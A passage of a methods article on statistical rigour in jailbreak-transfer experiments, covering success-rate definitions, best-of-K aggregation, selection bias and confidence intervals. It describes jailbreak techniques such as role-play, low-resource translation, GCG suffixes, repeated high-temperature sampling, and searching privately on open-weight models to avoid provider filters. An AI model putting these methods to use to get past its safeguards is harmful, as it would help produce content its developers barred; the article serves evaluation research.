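# Reproducibility and statistical rigour in comparing jailbreak transfer across frontier language models

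## What a jailbreak transfer experiment measures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Most chat models refuse a plain request for, say, help with a fraud or a defamatory letter. A jailbreak method rewrites the request or adds text to it, for example by putting it in a role-play, translating it into a language for which little training data exists, or appending a string of characters that a search program found. Here, "request" means the plain harmful question, and "attack prompt" means the text that a jailbreak method produces from it.

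Language models learn to refuse requests through training, as Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) describe in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further on example conversations and on preferences between answers. This later phase includes safety training, which makes refusal the likely response to the kinds of requests it covers. A common explanation of jailbreaks is that the learned refusal does not extend to unfamiliar wording. Angell and colleagues suspect a deeper cause in how models represent text internally, which would help explain why models sometimes share a weakness.

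A jailbreak transfers when an attack prompt found on one model, the source, also works on another, the target. Transfer matters mostly because outsiders have much more access to open-weight models than to closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it, choose its settings and inspect its internal calculations. With a closed model, outsiders can only send text and receive text back. Some search methods cannot run on a closed model because they need its internal calculations. Others need many queries, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider may notice and filter a long run of near-identical prompts. Transfer would remove both obstacles, since an attacker could do all the searching in private on an open-weight model and send the closed one only the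 finished prompt. Defenders can use transfer too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that tries each incoming prompt on a small model first and treats an unsafe answer as a warning.

In a direct attack, by contrast, the method works on the target itself and can revise its prompt after each refusal. Published tables often mix direct and transfer results. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran the attack method PAIR directly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GCG needs a model's internals, so they ran it on the open-weight model Vicuna and sent the resulting strings to the two GPT models. Both sets of results appear in the same columns, so a ranking of PAIR against GCG based on them partly reflects the access each method had.

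### From a set of requests to a rate

The researcher first picks the harmful requests. JailbreakBench has 100, spread across ten categories of misuse. Each request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, which helps identify models that refuse too much. Cai and colleagues used 50 requests from a refined version of AdvBench, an older collection.

Next, a jailbreak method turns the requests into attack prompts, usually testing them on the source model as it goes. Angell and colleagues instead applied 33 ready-made jailbreak strategies to each of 313 requests, without this testing, and sent all 10,329 attack prompts to 20 open-weight models. Any of the 20 could then serve as the source and any other as the target, which gives 380 ordered pairs.

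Researchers then send the attack prompts, unchanged, to the target models. The operator of a chat service normally puts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before the user's message, and a chat template wraps everything in markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Providers may also place a filter before or after the model, in which case the target is the whole service.

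The model then produces a response, which is partly random by design. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The temperature setting controls how often it draws less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. The draws come from a random-number generator that starts from a number called the random seed, so the same seed on the same software and hardware should reproduce the same response. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical responses from a hosted model. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work in which two versions of GPT-4 gave varying responses at that setting.

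*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what a full statement of settings looks like. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, it reports a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 (sampling from at most the 40 most probable tokens), a top-p of 0.9 (further limiting sampling to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability), a seed of 0, a repetition penalty and a context length limit. For Qwen3, it reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-k of 20. Models in the same comparison can therefore run under different settings, and it is not obvious that their settings should match. A researcher can use the same settings for every model or run each model under the settings people normally use for it.

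A judge then decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. In JailbreakBench, the judge compares the response with the original request. This is sensible because a model can comply with an attack prompt without giving anything the request asked for. Judges make mistakes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that these can distort the success rates.

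The last step is to combine the judgments into one number for the whole set of requests, the attack success rate (ASR). With one response per request, this is the one-shot rate. With several, the researcher needs a rule for when a request counts as a success. The best-of-K rate requires at least one of K responses to succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead requires every attempt to succeed, because it focuses on attacks that work reliably. Under either rule, the rate is a share of requests. Nguyen and colleagues at one point collected 100 responses to each of 50 requests, and those 5,000 responses still reduce to 50 yes-or-no results.

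The experiment should also include a no-attack control, in which the researcher sends the same requests unchanged, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Some models answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak, and those answers should not count as successes for the attack. Nguyen and colleagues include such a baseline, and so does *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of many jailbreak methods.

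### Three quantities with one name

Suppose a researcher develops 100 attack prompts on a source model, one for each of 100 requests, and sends all of them to a target model. If 40 succeed on the source, 30 on the target, and 24 on both, then 16 succeed only on the source, 6 only on the target, and 54 on neither.

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on source | 24 | 16 | 40 |
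| Fails on source | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

One measure of how well the attack transferred is the plain ASR on the target, which is 30%. *JailbreakRadar* reports this kind of figure as "transfer attack", for prompts generated on Vicuna and sent to seven other models, and JailbreakBench does the same in its GCG results for the GPT models. The figure describes how exposed the target is to someone who sends the whole batch without checking it first. The calculation leaves out the source model's responses, so the source matters only because the prompts came from it.

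Another answer is the conditional transfer rate, which is 60% because 24 of the 40 attack prompts that worked on the source also worked on the target. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) defines transferability this way, for instructions planted where a web-browsing agent will read them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) measures the same quantity, because its transfer test uses only jailbreaks that succeeded on the source. This rate suits an attacker who prepares in private, discards the 60 prompts that failed on the source, and wants to know how likely the remaining 40 are to work on the target.

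Neither figure shows whether success on the source is related to success on the target. To measure that, the researcher also has to test the source failures on the target. In the table, 6 of the 60 attack prompts that failed on the source worked on the target, or 10%. The lift is the difference between the 60% conditional transfer rate and this 10%, or 50 percentage points. Suppose that 24 of the 40 source successes and 36 of the 60 source failures work on a second target. The conditional transfer rate is again 60%, but the rate among the failures is also 60%, so the lift is zero. The second target is easier to break overall, and an attacker would gain nothing by testing prompts on the source first.

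A study that discards its source failures cannot calculate the lift. The closest published measure is probably the one Angell and colleagues use, which keeps every attack prompt. They measure a prompt's strength on the source by the judge's average score over ten responses, and count the prompt as a success on the target if the best of ten responses scores above 0.5. They then calculate the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher source strength than a randomly chosen one that failed there. A value of 0.5 means that the source results carry no information about the target. If source results are recorded only as success or failure, and ties count as half, the AUROC is about 0.79 for the invented table and exactly 0.5 for the weaker target.

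Lift still does not prove that two models share a flaw. If some requests are so mild that both models would answer them without the jailbreak, those requests count among the 24 joint successes and raise the lift. The no-attack control checks for this by sending the same requests without the jailbreak.

A paper's verbal definition of transfer can also differ from its formula. Cai and colleagues describe their transferability rate as the proportion of successful jailbreaks that carry over, which sounds like the conditional rate. However, their formula averages joint success over all requests, and with one response per prompt it would give 24 out of 100 here. In other papers the formula is clear, but what it measures depends on the pool of prompts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which draws on a public attack competition, divides the successful transfer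 attacks by all attacks tested. The result is a conditional transfer rate if every attack in the pool has already succeeded against its source model, and a plain ASR if the pool includes failures.

Joint success is useful for checking whether success on one model is related to success on the other. If the two were unrelated, 40% of 30%, or 12 prompts in 100, would be expected to work on both, but the table has 24. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets out this arithmetic for stacked defences, and the same arithmetic applies to a pair of models. The correlation between the two sets of results is the excess over independence, 0.24 − 0.40 × 0.30, divided by √(0.40 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.70), which comes to about 0.53. The highest possible correlation depends on the success rates. Two yes-or-no results can correlate perfectly only if their success rates are equal, and with rates of 40%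 and 30% the maximum is about 0.80. Correlations from pairs of models with different ASRs are therefore not directly comparable.

The conditional rate can also mislead, because it depends on which model is treated as the source. If the target in the table were the source, 24 of 30 successes would carry over, which is 80% instead of 60%. *It's a TRAP!* reports that transfer between agents is asymmetric. When two models are tested on the same attack prompts, some asymmetry follows from the definition of the rate alone whenever one model is easier to break than the other.

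Each of these figures has a different estimand, the true quantity it should estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing figures with different estimands.

Studies with several models usually arrange their results as a grid, with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. In the grid in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), the diagonal cells show direct attacks, where source and target are the same model, and the other cells show transferred attacks. Such grids are easy to misread because their cells may contain any of the quantities above.

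### Where chance and choice enter

Beyer and colleagues divide a safety evaluation into three stages, datasets, algorithms and evaluation, and find that papers often don't report choices made at each stage. A transfer experiment requires a few more choices because it involves a second model.

| Step | What the researcher chooses | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Test set, number of requests, rule for taking a subset | Which requests fall into a random subset |
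| Attack prompts | Source model, method, search budget, stopping rule, whether to keep failures | Random starting points and steps in the search |
| Success on the source | Number of responses, judge, threshold | Whether a weak prompt gets one lucky response |
| Sending to the target | Model version, system prompt, chat template, numerical precision, filters | Little on an open-weight model; unannounced changes on a closed one |
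| Responses | Temperature, top-k, top-p, length limit, number of attempts, seed | The draw of each token |
| Judging | Judge, its instructions, threshold, whether it reads the request or the attack prompt | The draw of the judge's own tokens, if it is a language model that samples |
| Aggregation | Any success, all successes or an average; which prompts form the denominator | Nothing new |

Researchers may make some of these choices without noticing. Software may store a model's parameters at reduced precision to save memory, or supply a default chat template that differs from the one the developer recommends. Greedy decoding is also a choice, and Beyer and colleagues call it the dominant setup in this field. They object that deployed chatbots generally sample their responses.

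In transfer experiments, chance in the source model's responses also helps determine which attack prompts enter the denominator of the conditional transfer rate. Suppose some of the 40 successful prompts work only once in ten tries. Most of those would fail if the researcher sent them to the source again, so even a perfect copy of the source model would show a conditional transfer rate below 100%. The researcher could estimate that rate by resending all 40 prompts to the source.

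When the target is a closed model, the researcher can't control several of the items in the table. The provider chooses any hidden instructions and filters and decides when to update the model. The same is true of a closed model used as a judge. Chao and colleagues found GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama-3-70B about equally good at judging, and chose Llama-3-70B partly because OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time.

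## Theory: when two attack success rates can be compared

If one jailbreak scores 65% on a model and another scores 40%, the first succeeded more often in that experiment. Researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the first jailbreak is the better method or that a model with a lower score is safer. In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues ask what must be true for the scores to support such conclusions.

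Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about future patients, so they treat the two percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. Now suppose the researchers had counted survival at two years for the new treatment and at three years for the standard one. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but they would still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies commonly make this kind of mistake, which no competent medical study would make.

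### What a success rate estimates

A measured ASR is an estimate, and its estimand depends on three things, which Chouldechova and colleagues together call a probabilistic threat model:

- the success criterion, a precise rule for which responses to a request count as undesirable;
- the distribution of requests, meaning the population of harmful requests that the claim is about;
- the attack conditions, which include what the attacker can see and change, how many tries the attacker gets, and whether the attack prompts come from the target itself or from another model.

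The estimand also depends on the aggregation rule, such as counting a request as a success if any of K responses succeeds. For a one-shot rate, the estimand is the probability that a single response to a request drawn from the distribution meets the success criterion under the stated conditions. Researchers cannot observe this probability directly, so they estimate it using a finite test set in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criterion.

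Two ASRs then support a comparison if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that someone who knew both estimands exactly could draw the conclusion from them. Measurement validity requires that the ASRs estimate those estimands accurately. A study can meet either condition without meeting the other. The paper gives the example of calling a response unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

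In a transfer experiment, the source model is one of the attack conditions. Success rates for prompts developed on Vicuna and on Llama 2 therefore have different estimands, even if the target is the same. Comparing them can show which source produces better attack prompts, but if the rates come from different papers, a lower rate in the later one does not show that the target became safer.

### One response against 392

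The paper's main case concerns two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation (GE), an attack that varies the decoding settings without changing the request. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for GE and 0.31 for GCG, the search method that needs a model's internals, and concluded that GE was more effective.

The GCG figure is a one-shot success rate, while the GE figure is close to a best-of-392 rate. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps on each request and then generated one response with the final string. For GE, they sampled 8 responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and the judge assessed only that one. The GE figure is still close to a best-of-392 rate because the ASR was only modestly higher when Chouldechova and colleagues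 had the judge assess all the responses.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a single response to a given request succeeds, and suppose that the responses are independent. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and K responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try on every request would score 1% on a one-shot measure and 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, on the best-of-392 measure used for GE. If every request had the same p, a best-of-392 rate of 0.89 would need a p of only about 0.6%.

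We can't tell from these two figures whether GCG is the better attack on equal terms, because its one-shot rate of 0.31 was never extended to 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its search and counting a success if any of them works.

Huang and colleagues could reply that their comparison was fair to an attacker, because 500 steps of search per request may take more computation than sampling 392 ordinary responses. This reply has some merit. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, equal numbers of responses need not mean equal computation. If the estimand were the chance of success for a given amount of computation, two attacks with very different numbers of responses might be comparable. But a paper making this comparison would have to measure the computation and let GCG use its share to test more than one string.

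An attack's own settings raise the same difficulty. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, with each of the method's three instruction templates and with one, two or three rounds of revision. Against the open-weight model Mistral-7B, the best of the nine combinations succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the average was 39.7%. The templates succeeded on partly different requests, so the three together, at three rounds, broke 88%. For an encoding-based attack with 36 combinations of settings, the best succeeded on 81%, the average was about 16%, and each request was broken by at least one combination.

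All of these could appear in a paper as "the ASR" of the attack. The 69% is the highest of several averages. The 88% is the average of the best result for each request, so it can't be lower than the 69%. The names don't help much, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for the highest-scoring single template and another used it for success with any of about 50 attempts on a request.

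### Equal averages that diverge

The formula converts p, the chance that one attempt at a single request succeeds, into a best-of-K chance for that request. A published one-shot rate is an average over many requests, so applying the formula to it does not put studies on the same scale.

Two models can have the same one-shot rate of 10% but different rates after ten attempts per request. Model A gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1 on every attempt at every request, so its ten-attempt rate is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Model B always gives a harmful answer to 10% of the requests and never to the rest, so its rate stays at 10%. A researcher who takes one response per request would report that the models are equally safe.

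Real models fall somewhere between these two. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution to describe how the chances vary across requests. This distribution can take many shapes on the range from 0 to 1, set by two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). The table adds two such models, again with a mean of 0.1.

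| Chances across requests | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.1 on every request | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Moderate spread: Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 53% | 85% |
| Wide spread: Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 26% | 37% |
| Model B: 1 on a tenth of requests, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A and B are the two extremes. For any one-shot rate m, the best-of-K rate must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^K, and it reaches the upper limit only if all requests have the same chance of success. For the same mean, the more the chances differ between requests, the less retrying generally helps. The limits are so far apart that either rate alone is of very little use for estimating the other. To convert between them, a researcher needs several responses to each request.

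Feng and colleagues found such a reversal when they tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 HarmBench requests. One attack makes small random changes to the text. The other, ADV-LLM, is a model trained to write adversarial endings for requests. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt, but the random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they had reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The ranking of two attacks can therefore depend on the number of attempts, even with the same judge, requests and target.

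Under the Beta model, the share of requests that survive K attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−α) when K is large. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, and these hold the rate down. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, had reached a similar result without assuming a particular distribution. In repeated attacks on several frontier models, they found that each individual request followed the formula, with the chance of survival falling by a constant factor at every attempt. The average over requests fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of K. They proved that such a power law appears in the average only when enough requests have very small chances, spread in a particular way near zero. The average for Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, which fits this explanation because every request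 succeeded within the available attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law, but its objection concerns the shape of the curve and does not affect the role of the spread.

Estimating p separately for each request and putting the estimates into the formula is better than using the average, but it is still biased. A request with no success in 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed, however many attempts are made. When Feng and colleagues used this method to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100, their predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average. Fitting the whole distribution of p first reduced the error to 1.7 points.

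### The resampling experiments on Llama 2

Chouldechova and colleagues suspected that much of GE's advantage came from the number of responses and had little to do with the decoding settings. To check, they reused Huang and colleagues' 100 requests and 49 decoding settings and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. They sampled 49 responses to every request under each setting, so they could calculate a one-shot rate and a best-of-49 rate from the same data.

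On the 13B chat model, the one-shot rate stayed around 0.2 in nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. The one-shot rate rose more on the 7B chat model, so the flat rate may not generalise beyond the 13B model.

The per-request results explain how one rate can rise while the other stays the same. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose for others from almost zero to slightly above it. For example, suppose one request has a 0.90 chance of success and ten others have a chance of 0. Raising the temperature lowers the first to 0.60 and raises each of the others to 0.03. The average chance is about 8% before and after. With 49 attempts, though, a request at 0.03 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.97^49, or 78%, and the request at 0.60 is still almost certain to succeed. The expected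 best-of-49 rate therefore rises from 9% to about 80%.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that high-temperature sampling raises the ASR only when combined with many attempts and a rule that counts any success. This partly contradicts the claim by Huang and colleagues that certain decoding settings make a model more vulnerable. Temperature still matters a great deal for an attacker who can try 49 times. But the data don't support the claim, at least for the 13B model, that a single response at a higher temperature is much more dangerous.

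If repetition alone can do this, a sophisticated jailbreak reported with a best-of-K rate should beat plain repetition. *JailbreakRadar*, in the version that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, compares 17 jailbreak methods on eight models with about 50 attempts per request, but its no-attack control uses only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent its 160 requests unchanged to a Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and got an ASR of 0.83. In the original study, the best method scored 0.88 on Llama 2 7B, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

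Several things make the 0.83 less reliable. The judge was different from the one in the original study, although the authors expect the two to agree mostly. The main text gives the model as the 7B version, but an appendix describes running these requests on the 13B version. A temperature of 2.0 is far above normal use and tends to produce garbled text, which a judge may mistake for compliance. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 attempts at each request, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would count an attack as successful on 39.5% of requests even if every attempt had failed, assuming the judge's errors were independent.

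Their own experiment tested repetition at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Llama 2 7B refused all 50 unchanged requests when asked once, according to each of three judges. After 100 responses to each request, the ASR was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and one author's informal reading gave about 42%. So the effect of repetition does not depend on extreme temperatures, but its size is uncertain. Even an effect of 42% is too large for a study to fairly compare a best-of-K attack with a one-shot control.

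### Requests that were never harmful

The requests are another weakness of the 0.83. *JailbreakRadar* reports high one-shot rates for its unchanged requests, from 0.31 on Llama 2 7B to 0.52 on Vicuna, and 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or a model may properly answer many of the requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and favoured the second explanation. The set has 16 categories of ten requests each, based on what the usage policies of large providers prohibit. The adult content category includes questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how adult websites' subscription model works. Answering these questions would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

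They checked each of the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force during the original study. A helpful answer would clearly violate the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly permissible. Many of the requests only ask whether the model can do something prohibited, rather than asking it to do so. One asks whether it can generate campaign materials for the interests of various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could help and asked which groups, apparently interpreting this as a marketing campaign. A judge that looks only for refusals would count this reply as a successful attack. *JailbreakRadar* had reported that jailbreaks reached an ASR above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Given these requests, that figure is poor evidence that the models violated the policy.

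The detailed review covers ten of the 160 requests, so the share of harmless requests in the whole set is unknown. Classifying borderline requests also takes judgement, because OpenAI's policy forbade "facilitating" political campaigning as well as performing it, and general advice might count as facilitation. The review still shows that the test set did not match the stated criterion, which is a failure of measurement validity.

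Harmless requests distort the comparison between two models even when both face the same set. Suppose that 30 of 100 requests are harmless and both models always answer them, and that attack prompts made from the other 70 succeed with a chance of 10% on the source and 30% on the target. The measured ASRs are then 37% and 51%, so a threefold difference in vulnerability appears as a ratio of 1.4. The conditional transfer rate is distorted more. Even if success on the source and on the target are unrelated among the 70 harmful requests, about 32 of the 37 source successes (87%) also succeed on the target, compared with 30% of the source failures. The harmless requests produce this entire 57-point lift.

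Comparisons between categories of harm have a related problem. Chouldechova and colleagues note that if a model has a higher ASR on adult content than on crime, the adult-content requests may just be milder, since nobody calibrates difficulty across categories. The comparison would make sense if the requests in each category were a sample of what users ask a deployed system, because the difference would then describe how the system behaves in ordinary use. However, developers usually write test sets by rules of thumb, and it is hard to say what population such a set represents. Two models tested on the same set can still be compared on that set, but extending the result to harmful requests in general requires a further argument as well as confidence intervals for sampling error.

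The other main validity question is about the judge. Two targets with the same true success rate can get different ASRs if the judge makes different errors on their responses.

### Selecting attack prompts on the source

The way a transfer study chooses its attack prompts can create a difference in success rate between source and target. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.2 chance of success on the source and the same chance on the target. A researcher sends each prompt to the source once, and about 200 succeed. The researcher then sends those to the target, where about 40 succeed.

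The measured success rate is now 100% on the source and 20% on the target, although by construction the two models are equally vulnerable to every prompt. The source rate is 100% only because the researcher kept the prompts whose source responses had succeeded and then counted those same responses again. If the researcher sends the 200 prompts to the source a second time, about 40 will succeed, as on the target, and the apparent failure of four-fifths of the attacks to transfer will disappear.

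*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data both to select cases and to draw conclusions about them. The fall on the second measurement is regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* illustrates the underlying variation with blood pressure, which usually differs between readings taken even minutes apart. Patients chosen for a very high reading will tend to have a lower one next time, and without a comparison group, researchers can easily mistake that fall for an effect of the treatment.

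Attack prompts normally differ in strength, and then selection does pick out better ones. If one success in one try is the condition for keeping a prompt, each prompt enters the kept set in proportion to its chance p. The expected success rate of the kept prompts on fresh source responses is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, which equals

m + V/m,

where m is the mean chance and V is the variance of the chances. With one attack prompt per request, V is the between-request variance. When all prompts are equally strong, V is zero and selection achieves nothing, as in the example above. If half of the prompts have a chance of 0.5 and the other half 0.02, the mean is 0.26 and the kept prompts succeed 48% of the time on fresh responses. This is better than 26% but a long way from 100%.

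A longer search makes the illusion worse. Suppose the researcher tries each of these prompts on the source up to 50 times and keeps it as soon as it succeeds. Nearly all the strong prompts are kept, but so are 64% of the weak ones, and the success rate on fresh attempts drops to 31%. Two studies could therefore report transfer rates of 48% and 31% only because one searched for longer, even with the same pool of prompts and a target exactly as vulnerable as the source.

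A stricter admission rule helps in some cases. *The Great Pretender* lets a researcher require several successes in a row on the source model before adding a prompt to the attack set. In the mixed pool, requiring three in a row would remove practically all the weak prompts and bring the fresh rate to 50%. In the pool where every prompt has a 0.2 chance of success, the same rule would keep about 8 prompts out of 1,000, and they would still succeed only 20% of the time.

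The effect is large in real data. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) took attack prompts that had already drawn a harmful response from a model and sent each one to that model 100 more times. At temperature 1, text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time on average, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. For text, the rate ranged from 14.9% on Gemini Pro to 46.0% on Claude Sonnet. If a researcher sent the Gemini Pro prompts to a new model and 15% succeeded, they might report that the attack barely transfers, even though the prompts did no better on Gemini Pro itself. The rate varies too much between models for a single correction factor to work.

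The same bias affects grids of source and target models. If the researcher calculates the diagonal cells, which show direct attacks, from the same responses used to select the prompts, those cells will be at or near 100% whatever the models are like. The other cells come from fresh responses, so part of the difference between them and the diagonal is due to procedure. Using fresh responses for the diagonal as well makes the cells comparable. The loss in transfer is then the gap between the source model's success rate on fresh responses and the target model's rate for the same prompts.

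This loss and the lift can lead to quite different conclusions about transfer. If every prompt has a 0.2 chance of success on both models, the loss is zero because the kept prompts do equally well on either. The lift is also zero, because the prompts that failed on the source also succeed on the target 20% of the time. The lift is zero here because all the prompts were equally strong, so one response from the source could not be used to pick out stronger ones. It does not mean that the attacks failed to transfer.

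### When no comparable rate is needed

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that produces rates for comparison. Much red teaming instead aims to learn whether a failure is possible at all, or to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, and it produces a set of examples. For these purposes, the requests need not represent any population, the attackers can change their methods as they go, and it doesn't matter if one attacker tries 10 times and another 1,000.

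Likewise, one attack prompt developed on an open-weight model and confirmed to work on a closed one proves that transfer between the two is possible, and the provider can act on it without knowing the success rate. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. If every attack prompt had a 1% chance of working on the target, a team that sent 50 of them would see no successes about 60% of the time.

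## Theory: sampling error and the number of requests needed

Even with the right estimand and an accurate judge, a success rate can be far from the true value because it comes from a limited number of requests. Beyer and colleagues list the sizes of the common test sets, and most have roughly 100 to 500 harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313, HarmBench 400 and AdvBench 520. Researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes just 40 or 50 requests, and many don't document how they chose them.

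If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the measured ASR is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. With 20 successes in 40 requests, the interval is about 34% to 66%, and with 250 in 500 it is still 45.5% to 54.5%. Few safety papers report any interval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide to AI evaluation in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors for benchmark scores.

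Small public test sets can leave even a large laboratory's result in doubt. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that their o1 model resisted more jailbreaks than existing models and refused fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues checked this by comparing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts they estimated from a published figure. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 requests and Claude to 247. If the two models were equally safe, a gap this large would have a probability of about 0.004. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, o1 answered 232 of 250 and Claude 222, and the corresponding probability is 0.12. The claim requires both differences, so the public datasets alone are inconclusive. Beyer and colleagues still accept the claim because OpenAI also had results from larger internal datasets. But the StrongREJECT difference is less certain than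 it looks, because human graders put the two models at 92% and 90%, which gives a probability of 0.38.

### Intervals for one rate

The textbook interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of requests. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve.

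The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from the measured rate p̂. It contains every candidate that differs from p̂ by at most 1.96 times that candidate's standard error. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a candidate only if that true rate would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as low.

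| Successes | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 of 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 15 of 50 | 17.3% to 42.7% | 19.1% to 43.8% | 17.9% to 44.6% |
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% |

The three methods nearly agree in the last row. They differ most when successes are rare, as they usually are for a well-defended model. With no successes in 50 requests, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to refuse every time.

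Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions to measure how often different 95% confidence intervals contain the true rate, which they drew uniformly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

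An average over all true rates understates the problem for rare successes. If the true ASR is 2%, a test of 50 requests produces no successes 36% of the time, and the Wald interval then misses the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals based on the CLT for evaluations with many questions. The choice between Wald and Wilson intervals hardly matters with thousands of requests, but with 50 or 100 a researcher gains nothing by using Wald, since standard software calculates the Wilson interval just as easily.

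Even when none of n requests succeeds, the result puts an upper limit on the true success rate. A rate p produces no successes with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With no successes in 50 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and with none in 100 it could be as high as 3.0%. To claim an ASR below 1% at 95% confidence, a researcher needs at least 299 requests with no successes. Sending each of 100 requests ten times does not raise n to 1,000. If a model always answers 3% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, a random set of 100 will contain none of the answerable ones about 5% of the time, however often the researcher repeats them.

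### More requests or more responses

Suppose a study sends n requests to a model and collects m responses to each. Each request has its own chance of success, p, whose variance across requests is V (the between-request variance). If each request has only one attack prompt, V also includes variation from luck in the search for that prompt.

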